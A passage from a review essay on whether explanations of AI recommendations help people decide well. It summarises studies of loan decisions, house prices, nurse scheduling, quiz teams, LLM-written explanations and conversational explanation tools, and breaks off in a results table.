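- In 5, it allowed verification and there was synergy. These were a maze and several kinds of question answering.

Most of the failures involved feature-based explanations, including one in a financial lending task. Two of the three ambiguous cases come from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which are among the few in Berger's reanalysis that combined explanations with feedback. People in those experiments achieved synergy when they saw only recommendations and confidence scores, so some of Berger's +0.30 result may not be due to explanations.

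Feature lists rarely let an officer verify a recommendation, because a wrong recommendation can have sensible reasons, as with the out-of-date income that only a payslip would expose. A correct recommendation can also come with an odd reason. An officer who notices the odd reason still doesn't know the right answer, so she has to assess the application from the beginning and saves no time.

An explanation's format matters less than what a person can do with it. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable encyclopedia, a person can verify the answer from the highlighted text alone. But highlighting the enthusiastic phrases in a film review doesn't let a person verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

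Some explanations also let users verify only part of the AI's answer. If a highlighted route crosses a wall, the AI's route is wrong, but another route may exist. Similarly, a factory worker can compare the spot a heatmap marks on a circuit board with a picture of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing. If the heatmap marks nothing, the worker still has to search the board for any defects the AI missed.

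This may explain the contrast between the factory and the X-rays. The picture of a faultless board made defects easy to confirm, even for untrained people recruited online. Their balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points with heatmaps. A marked area on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to judge whether the shadow there is a lesion. However, this interpretation came after the results, and Senoner and colleagues did not design either experiment to test it.

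Repayment is harder to verify than any of these, because it may depend on an illness or a redundancy that hasn't happened yet. The officer can verify the recorded figures, but no explanation can establish that the recommendation is right.

This uncertainty is also a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose the officer follows the model's recommendations to accept two applicants with identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, she relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, although she could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether she followed the AI when she had reason to expect it to do better than she would. That is a fairer test of her judgement, but it requires an estimate of how often she and the AI are each right on similar cases.

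The list of 29 tasks has two weaknesses as evidence for the thesis. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. The successful explanations also came from tasks with definite answers, whereas many of the failures involved predicting what a person would do. Task difficulty could therefore explain some of the pattern that they attribute to the explanations.

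### Real and random heatmaps

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every feature relates to the outcome. An explanation gives this person no new information, because software calculates it from features and a prediction they already have. Explanations can therefore help real people only if those people are not making full use of the information they have.

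The information available for a decision limits how much an explanation can improve it. Suppose 70% of a bank's borrowers repay, so approving everyone is right 70% of the time. If the best possible use of the borrowers' files would be right 74% of the time, no explanation based on those files can raise a loan officer's expected accuracy above 74%. A researcher can estimate this limit before recruiting anyone, then ask a few people to do the task without explanations to see how much of the available information they already use.

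Guo and colleagues applied this approach to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The explanations were similar reviews, heatmaps of word importance computed with LIME, or heatmaps that highlighted random words. The gain from an explanation is people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
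|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The random heatmap contained no information about the review or the model, so it couldn't have helped anyone verify a recommendation. It still improved accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for the LIME heatmap, and the intervals overlap. This counts against the general claim that explanations improve accuracy only by letting people check the answer.

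Fok and Weld's narrower claim about synergy still holds. They list Lai and Tan's experiment among those without synergy, but they accept that explanations can improve accuracy when an AI is much better than people at a task, because anything that makes people trust it more will bring their accuracy closer to the AI's. Guo and colleagues found that people spotting fake reviews without explanations captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the text, so they had a lot to gain from following the AI. An officer whose accuracy improved for this reason would not be checking the model's work, and the explanation would be just as persuasive when the model was wrong.

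In the other reanalysed experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, even when experts wrote them. They contained almost no useful information that people had missed in their own judgements. Guo and colleagues argue that a trial without explanations would have predicted this result.

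Their theoretical objection to Fok and Weld is that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer, if it correlates with whether the model is right. An extreme example is Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlighting would not help users verify an answer, but users who had learned the pattern could even achieve synergy if they were good enough at the task themselves.

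The objection shows that such explanations are possible, not that they are common, and neither reanalysed experiment clearly shows one producing synergy. The objection also suggests why outcome feedback might matter. People can check a highlighted route through a maze the first time they see one, but they can learn what a highlighted comma means only by finding out which answers were wrong.

### Ranges instead of single changes

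Predicting house prices also tests whether explanations have to be verifiable, because users can't verify a predicted price from its explanation. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people recruited online estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each participant received SHAP scores, ordinary counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals (which give a range for each feature instead of a single value), or no explanation.

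For the refused loan applicant, an ordinary counterfactual is an income of 46 with a debt of 1. An interval counterfactual could be an income from 46 to 50 with a debt from 0 to 1, which shows the applicant that they don't have to hit one exact target. Any combination in those ranges reaches the pass mark, since even the lowest income with the highest debt scores 46 − 2 + 6 = 50. In the experiment, the counterfactuals described changes that would lower a house's predicted price by €50,000.

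Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and their assigned explanation, and learned the true price after each estimate. Compared with the group that had no explanation, errors were smaller by about 0.16 standard deviations with intervals, 0.12 with ordinary counterfactuals and 0.10 with SHAP scores. Only the result for intervals was statistically significant.

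Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of explanation, so their data do not establish their conclusion that intervals are superior. All three estimates are also close to Haag's average gain, so the results are compatible with every type having the same small effect.

In the next 20 trials, participants saw only the features of each house and estimated both its true price and the AI's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. The explanations may have helped people use a prediction they could see, but participants showed no sign of having learned more about house prices or the model.

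Finally, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate each price or to do it themselves. People who had received interval explanations chose the AI more often than those who had received none, but only when they could see all the features. This might have been a good choice, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether the same people would have stopped relying on a less accurate AI.

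If the gain from intervals is real, it is further evidence that an explanation can improve estimates without allowing verification. It isn't evidence for or against synergy, because no group worked entirely without the AI's predictions in the first part of the experiment. Every participant also learned the true price after each of the first 40 trials, so the experiment can't show whether interval explanations would have helped people who never found out how far off they were.

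## How people use explanations while they decide

Two loan officers who follow the same recommendation may have used its explanation very differently. One might have compared the debt listed in the explanation with the applicant's bank statement. The other might already have decided to refuse the loan, seen that the AI's recommendation matched, and read no further. Counting correct decisions doesn't capture this difference, so some researchers also record how long people spend on an explanation, where they look, or what they say while deciding.

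### Little time for explanations that agree

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants barely read them. Their analysis covers 283 people recruited online, who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. About three quarters of participants also saw a feature-based explanation, presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

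Spillner and colleagues hid a test in one explanation, which told participants to choose the incorrect answer. Of the people who saw it, 87% failed, and the researchers first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. But accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after participants saw the AI's answers, and people who made their final choice in under two seconds were no less accurate than those who took longer.

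The hidden test was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so it suggests only that people skip explanations of answers they already accept. The timings are consistent with this, as participants took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

Skimming the explanation is partly sensible when participants agree with the AI. If the AI's mistakes were independent of theirs, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, participants might miss the error because they pay the explanation little attention and nothing else on the screen would prompt them to reconsider.

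When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

Participants took about four times as long over their final answer with a text explanation as with none, and the odds that they would switch were 6.5 times as high. However, the study tested text and bar charts in a second round, with a different AI from the one used in the round that tested highlighting and no explanation. Some of the difference may therefore come from the AI instead of the format.

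### Looking away from the schedule

Eye tracking can show what people stop looking at when they read an explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, including 12 ward managers or their assistants, wore eye-tracking glasses while they used software that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan. The participants accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. A typical explanation was "reduction of overstaffing", which the software took from the rule behind the suggestion.

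| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions and explanations (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Both shifts in viewing time were statistically significant, but the differences in acceptance and confidence were not. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations replaced some of the staff's own checking and served mainly as reassurance.

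This is plausible, but the data fit other interpretations. Extra text takes time to read, so its share of viewing time would rise even if people checked the schedule as carefully as before. A short reason might also help a planner find the shift to check, which would make checking faster. The study did not measure whether the staff accepted good suggestions and declined bad ones, so it can't show whether looking less at the schedule did any harm.

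Eleven staff members found the explanations useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but the number of suggestions they accepted hardly changed. Three people did not notice the explanations.

In another part of the study, the same staff used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences. Some versions had a shaded band around the forecast that was wider on less certain days. When asked which day was the most uncertain, people often chose the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even with a note explaining how to read it. Their average confidence in their decisions was 3.94 out of seven with the band, down from 5.00 without it. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but people who misread the band will doubt the wrong days. Several Merlin users had asked for a measure of the app's confidence, and this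 result suggests that such a measure needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### Explanations and people's own judgement

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud, because timings and eye movements don't show what people are thinking. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They all judged 16 cases alone and then again with AI predictions, ten of which were right.

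For eight cases, participants saw a feature-based explanation produced with LIME, either as a bar chart or as highlighted words. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

In the recordings, people overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong view of the case. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the prediction. Some disagreed with the weight the explanation gave to a feature. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

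The table shows how many final answers were correct across the two tasks combined. People were right about 61% of the time alone, 62.5% with feature-based explanations and 71% with examples. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases, so only the examples produced synergy, meaning that people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

| AI's prediction | Participant's first answer | Correct with feature-based explanations | Correct with examples |
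|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |

People gave more correct answers with examples than with feature-based explanations only when the AI was wrong (34 out of 78, compared with 16 out of 78). When the AI was right, they gave 114 correct answers out of 130 with either type of explanation.

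Of those 34 successes, 20 came from the 23 cases, out of 78, in which the AI had also been wrong about both of the similar examples. In the other 55 cases, participants were right only 14 times, little better than with feature-based explanations. The examples seem to have helped mainly by warning people that the AI made mistakes on similar cases. This warning never appeared when the AI was right.

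A feature attribution contains no such clear warning. A few participants became suspicious when the features pointed in both directions, but the features also did this in many cases where the AI was right. The refused applicant's three contributions all point towards refusal, so they would not make a loan officer suspicious. She would have good reason for suspicion if she saw two earlier applicants with similar records who repaid after the model had recommended refusing them.

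Feature-based explanations also affected how people formed their own view. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. In 18 cases, participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In eight of these, they acknowledged having only a weak view of their own; in six, they found the explanation reasonable; and in four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway.

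Reading an explanation critically could also make a decision worse. In six cases, a participant abandoned a correct initial answer even though the AI agreed with it, usually because they objected to a detail of the explanation, such as the precise weight of one feature.

No group in the study saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, so the recommendations alone might have caused many of the same errors. Of the two formats, only the examples included true answers for similar cases, so participants may have benefited more from that extra information than from the format. The researchers also chose cases with more AI errors than usual, which gave the examples more chances to be useful. Most participants were highly educated and familiar with machine learning.

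Participants' preferences did not reliably match what helped them. Eleven preferred the feature-based explanations, but seven of them made better decisions with examples.

### When an explanation mentions gender

If an explanation shows that a model relies on gender or race, people might override its unfair recommendations. The think-aloud recordings contain some evidence of this. Some participants, mainly those with machine learning experience, discounted predictions when gender had a high weight in the explanation or when the AI had made different predictions for examples of different genders.

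Discounting a prediction does not necessarily make the decision fairer. A prediction that depends partly on gender can still be correct, and a person who overrides it may make a different mistake. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether people's final decisions treated men and women alike.

The reaction also depends on the explanation including gender, and an attribution can understate gender's role, as in the removals company example. Rollwagen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that explanations can make an unfair system seem fairer.

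### People who enjoy thinking hard

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two of their earlier experiments to examine whether people who enjoy effortful thinking make better use of explanations. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a questionnaire. In one experiment, 146 people decided on loan applications, and in the other, 96 people screened job candidates. Participants saw either how much each feature of the case contributed to the AI's recommendation or a more general account of how the model decides, such as a set of rules.

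The trait made a difference when the AI was wrong and reported low confidence:

| Need for cognition | Copied the AI's mistake, with the general account | Copied the AI's mistake, with feature contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% |
| High | 17% | 24% |

Seeing feature contributions helped people with a low need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking less) resist the AI's mistakes, but seemed to make other people more likely to repeat those mistakes. Cau and Spano suggest that people who think harder about an explanation may persuade themselves to accept it.

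The evidence for this reversal is thin. It rests on 133 decisions, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The paper's regression table also implies much higher rates of copying in the hiring task, between 62% and 81%, although the effects are in the same direction. Since everyone in the analysis saw an explanation, the results can't show whether either kind was better than none. A bank would need stronger evidence before giving its officers different explanations based on a personality questionnaire.

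In the think-aloud study, people considered the explanations carefully enough to discuss them and still followed many wrong predictions, which fits the idea that effort can backfire. Getting people to pay attention is unlikely to be enough if the explanation gives them no way to spot a mistake.

### Written explanations by language models

A language model can write its reasons in ordinary prose, which most people find easier to follow than a bar chart. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prose explanations improve decisions. Each of the 320 participants predicted either people's incomes or whether secondary school students would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation that the researchers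 had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. More persuasive text did not lead to more reliance. Only neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase in reliance over predictions alone. Mildly persuasive text had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance fell back with extremely persuasive text, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

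In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw explanations followed the AI's wrong predictions more often than those who did not, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for correct predictions. This may be why greater reliance did not improve accuracy. The explanations seem to have made the AI more convincing without helping people judge when it was right.

Every participant learned the correct answer after each decision. Berger and colleagues had suggested that such feedback might make explanations useful, but it did not here. This is only weak evidence against their idea, because participants made just 20 decisions after a short practice, and the prose may have contained no pattern that distinguished the model's mistakes from its correct answers.

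In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a written explanation convincing. They organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. In the part that tested their use of advice, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% for the teams' first answers to 81.7% for their final ones. Choosing a correct AI answer whenever there was one would have given 77.6%, so the teams and AIs did better together than either would have alone.

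The researchers measured 57 characteristics of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI's answer was correct and whether the team chose it. The best predictors of correctness included how well the explanation showed understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The teams' choices were more closely related to surface characteristics, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) and how many words overlapped (63%). Using evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and the teams' choices.

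This does not prove that quotations persuaded the teams, who were choosing an answer as well as an explanation and might have chosen the answer for other reasons. A language model also rated understanding and coherence, and it may have given higher ratings to explanations whose answers it recognised as correct.

Video recordings suggest that the explanations had a limited role. One researcher noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer. Teams attributed 54.8% of these revisions to agreement between the AI systems, 35.0% to their own knowledge and only 4.4% to the explanations, although they may not have mentioned everything that influenced them.

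Quotations and highlighted words can also leave out the connection that a reader needs to check. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking in which the most important words are "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A list of these words does not show that the model may have relied on a match between the Rodney in the claim and the Rodney in the evidence, so a reader can't judge whether that connection is sound.

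### Checking, confirming and reassurance

These studies suggest that people use explanations to check an answer, to confirm what they already believe, or as a sign that the recommendation is good.

Researchers have heard people try to check an AI's answers. In a quiz round, one AI agreed with a team's answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question. Gor and colleagues also found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. There is much weaker evidence that people can check answers successfully using a list of features. In the think-aloud study, participants rarely caught the AI's mistakes this way, as the verification thesis would predict.

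The best-supported use of explanations in these studies is confirming an existing view. Spillner and colleagues measured this across thousands of decisions, and the quiz tournaments show how it can go wrong. Overall, teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because wrong answers that an AI also gives tend to be plausible. Agreement from an AI also matters even without an explanation, so these results don't show how much the explanation adds to people's confidence.

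The strongest evidence that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality comes from controlled experiments that used random explanations, such as the heatmaps in the fake review study. The nurse-scheduling results and the greater reliance on neutral text fit this interpretation, but the explanations in both studies also had meaningful content that could have influenced people. The evidence therefore firmly establishes that an explanation can increase reliance without useful content, but not how often this happens at work.

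## Giving the user a more active part: tests of the alternatives

A loan officer may skim an explanation partly because of how the software is designed. Usually, the system makes a recommendation, such as refusing a loan, and lists reasons for it, and the officer can only accept or reject the recommendation. If the reasons don't persuade her, nothing else on the screen helps her decide.

One source of this complaint is research on how people explain things in conversation. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) summarises Rohlfing and colleagues' view that explaining is joint work. The explainer keeps checking what the listener has understood (monitoring) and adjusts the help to fit (scaffolding). Neither person knows at the start exactly what the listener is missing, and they find out by talking.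 A list of features that the software fixed in advance doesn't allow for this checking and adjusting.

The best-known version of the complaint is in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023), by the same Tim Miller who surveyed research on everyday explanation. He asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. One always announces the right decision and then justifies it, while the other asks what you propose to do and gives you evidence for and against it. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred the first friend. The audience was choosing the friend who sounded more appealing, so the vote doesn't show whose help leads to better decisions.

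Miller's main argument is that explanations of AI recommendations address a different question from the one the decision-maker is trying to answer. A doctor wants to know what is causing a patient's symptoms, so she thinks of possible diseases and looks for evidence for and against each one. An explanation of an AI diagnosis covers why the software produced that output. Even if it includes why the AI chose one disease over another, it gives only reasons against the other disease. If that other disease is the right diagnosis, she needs the evidence for it.

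The complaint combines three claims:

1. The format gives users no way to ask questions or test their own ideas.
2. Users behave passively and don't engage with explanations.
3. This passivity causes errors, so more active users would make better decisions.

Anyone can check the claim about format by looking at the screen. Inattention to explanations is well documented, although Miller points out that the participants in those experiments were members of the public with little at stake. The claim about errors is the hardest to establish, because testing it requires comparing people who have a more active part with people who don't.

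### Evaluative AI

Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, which gives evidence about the options and leaves the choice to the user. He illustrates it with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions:

1. The doctor supplies a magnified image of the lesion and details such as where it is on the body.
2. The software rules out the unlikely options among seven possible diagnoses. Three remain: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin).
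3. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
4. The software lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).
5. The doctor examines the other options if she wants to, and makes the diagnosis herself.

Miller supports showing both sides by citing Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who settled on a diagnosis quickly and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This suggests that an early hypothesis does little harm if people test it, so an AI recommendation might do little harm if the software also showed the evidence against it.

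Evaluative AI differs most from feature attribution when there are many options. A loan officer has only two, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. For example, the applicant's colleague has an income of 40, a debt of 2 and 5 years of employment. Compared with the average applicant, income contributes −10 to the colleague's score, debt +6 and years employed nothing. An officer who asked for the evidence on both sides would see that low debt supports the loan and low income counts against it, which the attribution already shows. The main difference would be that the officer gets no recommendation. For the refused applicant, all three features count against the loan, so the officer would see nothing in its favour unless the software could also use outside records such as a recent payslip.

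Miller offered the skin lesion prototype as an illustration and did not test it on doctors. A case study by Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, comes closer to a test. For 18 months they followed a Norwegian team developing a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it with nine infants. The team could show the clinicians a prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians always formed their own view first.

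The developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP and LIME. When they asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, the clinicians couldn't say. The team then showed them predictions alone and waited for questions. The first infant's predicted risk was 1%, which matched the clinicians' view, and they shrugged. The second infant's was also 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, called Hanne in the paper, asked if she could see what the model had detected in the video.

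The developers then watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same sign. This gave the developers the idea to graph the predicted risk for each five-second segment of the video. For the third infant, the overall predicted risk was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little on its own.

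The system predicted a 76% risk for the eighth infant, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the disorder, but decided to watch the infant more closely.

These clinicians were active users, although their graph resembled a feature-based explanation in that it pointed to parts of a video much as a heatmap points to parts of an X-ray. They had the skill to judge what they found there. However, the system gave a single prediction instead of evidence for and against several diagnoses, so the study only partly tested Miller's proposal. Sporsem and colleagues also did not measure accuracy. Clinicians can usually diagnose the disorder confidently only between the ages of one and two, so nobody could say at the time whether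 the 76% was a useful warning or a false alarm. Two of the paper's authors were also informants in the study, and the hospital and university may profit from the system.

Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians who compare their own assessment with the system's can get an illusion of understanding. A clinician who sees a clenched fist where the graph rises may conclude that the fist caused the rise, but the graph shows only when the predicted risk rose. She might then trust the system too much because its reasoning seems to match hers. Hanne's first thought about the eighth infant, "what did I miss?", may be a sign of such trust.

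### Selective explanations

People normally choose which causes to mention to suit the listener, and selective explanations imitate this. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Selective Explanations* by asking people to judge, with an AI's help, whether film reviews were positive or negative. The software highlighted the ten words that LIME identified as mattering most to the AI's prediction. The selective version greyed out those that a person would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" or "movie".

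In the first experiment, with 118 people, some participants wrote down the words they thought important in ten reviews, and others agreed or disagreed with the AI's choice of highlighted words. A simple model used each person's answers to predict which words that person would consider irrelevant, and personalised the highlights for 20 new reviews. A control group saw the original highlights and gave no input.

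The personalised highlights did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance. Participants who had given input found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the task more mentally demanding. Asking people to write down words worked poorly, because they named only 11 different words on average and focused on positive ones, while people who responded to the AI's choices endorsed about 52 words.

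In the second experiment, 161 new participants gave no input. The software used the majority view of the people who had responded to the AI's choices in the first experiment. The table shows the results for participants who judged randomly selected reviews.

| | Original highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong AI predictions followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |
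| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row follows from the published averages because the AI was wrong about exactly half the reviews. Selective highlights made people much less likely to follow wrong predictions without making them reject correct ones. Appropriate reliance requires both, and the gain is far larger than explanations usually produce.

However, these participants were no more active than the control group, since they did the same task with different highlights. When the AI was wrong, greying out words raised the share of the remaining highlights that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. In effect, participants received a second opinion from people who knew which words matter in a film review. A panel that knows little about lending might not improve a loan officer's decisions in the same way.

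Giving input seems to have affected people's opinion of the AI more than their decisions. Ratings of the AI's usefulness rose in the first experiment but not in the second, and Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the chance to give input and have some control. The two experiments had different participants, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment. The gain in accuracy also needs to be replicated, because it did not appear in another part of the second experiment, where everyone judged the same 20 reviews as in the first. Lai and colleagues think that set was unrepresentative, because mistakes in the first experiment were concentrated in two of its reviews.

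Selecting features that people consider relevant could also hide bad reasons. The words that exposed Ribeiro and colleagues' untrustworthy classifier, "Posting" and "Host", are ones a reader would call irrelevant to religion. Lai and colleagues kept irrelevant words visible in grey partly to avoid losing such information. They also suggest two other ways to select features, which the experiments did not test. Someone looking for faults in a model could see the most surprising features first, and a refused applicant could say which features they can change and get advice about those.

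### Deciding first or waiting

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but delays it. The software may require people to make their own decision before they see the AI's, or make them wait for it, so that they think about the case themselves. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such techniques in 2021. According to Miller, people using these techniques followed wrong recommendations slightly less often than people given ordinary explanations, but did not perform significantly better overall. They also liked these techniques least.

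If people reject more wrong recommendations but their overall performance does not improve, they may also be rejecting more correct ones, or the improvement may be too small for the experiment to detect. A later paper, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), describes the result less cautiously, citing the same experiment as showing that cognitive forcing can effectively reduce over-reliance.

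Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation does not prevent over-reliance. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment did this and still often gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. The experiment can't show whether deciding first reduces over-reliance, because every participant did it. Miller objects to cognitive forcing because people still eventually receive the same single recommendation and the same reasons for it.

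### Conversations about loan decisions

A conversational system lets users ask for the explanation they want. He et al. at Delft University of Technology tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the advice, and four groups could also explore explanations from five methods, including SHAP, a counterfactual, and a tool for entering different figures and seeing the new prediction.

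| Group | How participants explored the explanations | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only support | No explanations | 22 |
| Dashboard | Choosing a method from tabs | 34 |
| Guided chat | Choosing questions with buttons | 52 |
| Evaluative chat | The same, with prompts about the three features they had relied on most | 45 |
| Language model chat | Typing any question for GPT-4 to answer using the five methods | 62 |

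He and colleagues took the idea for the evaluative chat from Miller. The chat encouraged participants to examine their own reasons. For example, someone who had based their first decision on income might be prompted to look at how income affects the model's predictions. But this group also saw the AI's recommendation.

People understood the AI somewhat better with the conversations than with the dashboard, and trusted it more. However, He and colleagues found clear over-reliance on the AI with both, and the language model made it worse. Across all five groups, people were right 64.5% of the time and the AI 70%. People did not follow the AI blindly, since they switched to its answer in only about half of the cases where they had first disagreed.

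He and colleagues suspect that exploring explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they believed they understood the system better than they did. A fluent answer from a language model could strengthen this illusion by making the explanation sound more plausible. People in the language model group still relied too much on the AI, even though the study design made them the most active group and they spent nearly three times as long on the study as people with AI-only support.

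### Language models as explainers

People in the Delft study could get answers to their questions, but if explaining is joint work, the explainer must also notice what the other person has misunderstood. Fichtel and colleagues examined whether a language model could do this. They analysed conversations in which 277 people spent up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, the sleep cycle or a board game from Meta's Llama 3.1. One version of the model had only a short instruction to explain the topic, while the other had detailed instructions to monitor the person's understanding and adapt to it.

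With the detailed instructions, the model asked more questions to test what people knew, and people sent more messages (9.3 on average, compared with 8.2). This seems to have improved understanding in some cases, but the model didn't consistently track what people understood and adjust its explanations. Both versions tended to deliver monologues. Newer models may do better. The study shows how well the model could teach a topic. Because participants had no AI recommendation to judge, it can't show whether such conversations help people catch an AI's mistakes.

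### Correcting wrong inferences

A user can only ask a useful follow-up question if they realise the explanation hasn't already answered it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and charts showing how the applicant's score would change with each feature. They answered the same four questions from each explanation, although none of the explanations contained all four answers.

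Interviewees usually found the answer to a question when the explanation contained it, but when it didn't, they rarely said so and instead assumed something that let them answer anyway. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. One inferred from the attribution that features with negative contributions must have low values and that the applicant should increase those values.

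If the refused loan applicant followed that last rule, they would take on more debt, which would lower their score further. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this kind of inference unreliable, and the interviewees made it without realizing they were guessing.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Interviewees tended to stick with a favourite explanation and either ignore the others or treat them as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not solve the problem either, because it never told people why their earlier inference was wrong.

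The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that addresses the mistake directly. When a user asks a question, it works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question, using notes that the researchers wrote about each method's purpose and limits.
3. If the explanation can't answer it, the chatbot tells the user why.
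4. The chatbot then shows a different explanation that can answer the question.

Conventional software calculates the explanations, so the language model doesn't invent the numbers.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system with 316 people, who saw either a feature attribution or charts of how the score changed with each feature. One group had no chatbot, one had a version that stopped after the third step, and one had the full system. After practising on two applicants, participants answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The table shows how often they recognised that a question could not be answered from the explanation.

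| Explanation | No chatbot | Told about the limits | Told about the limits and shown another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
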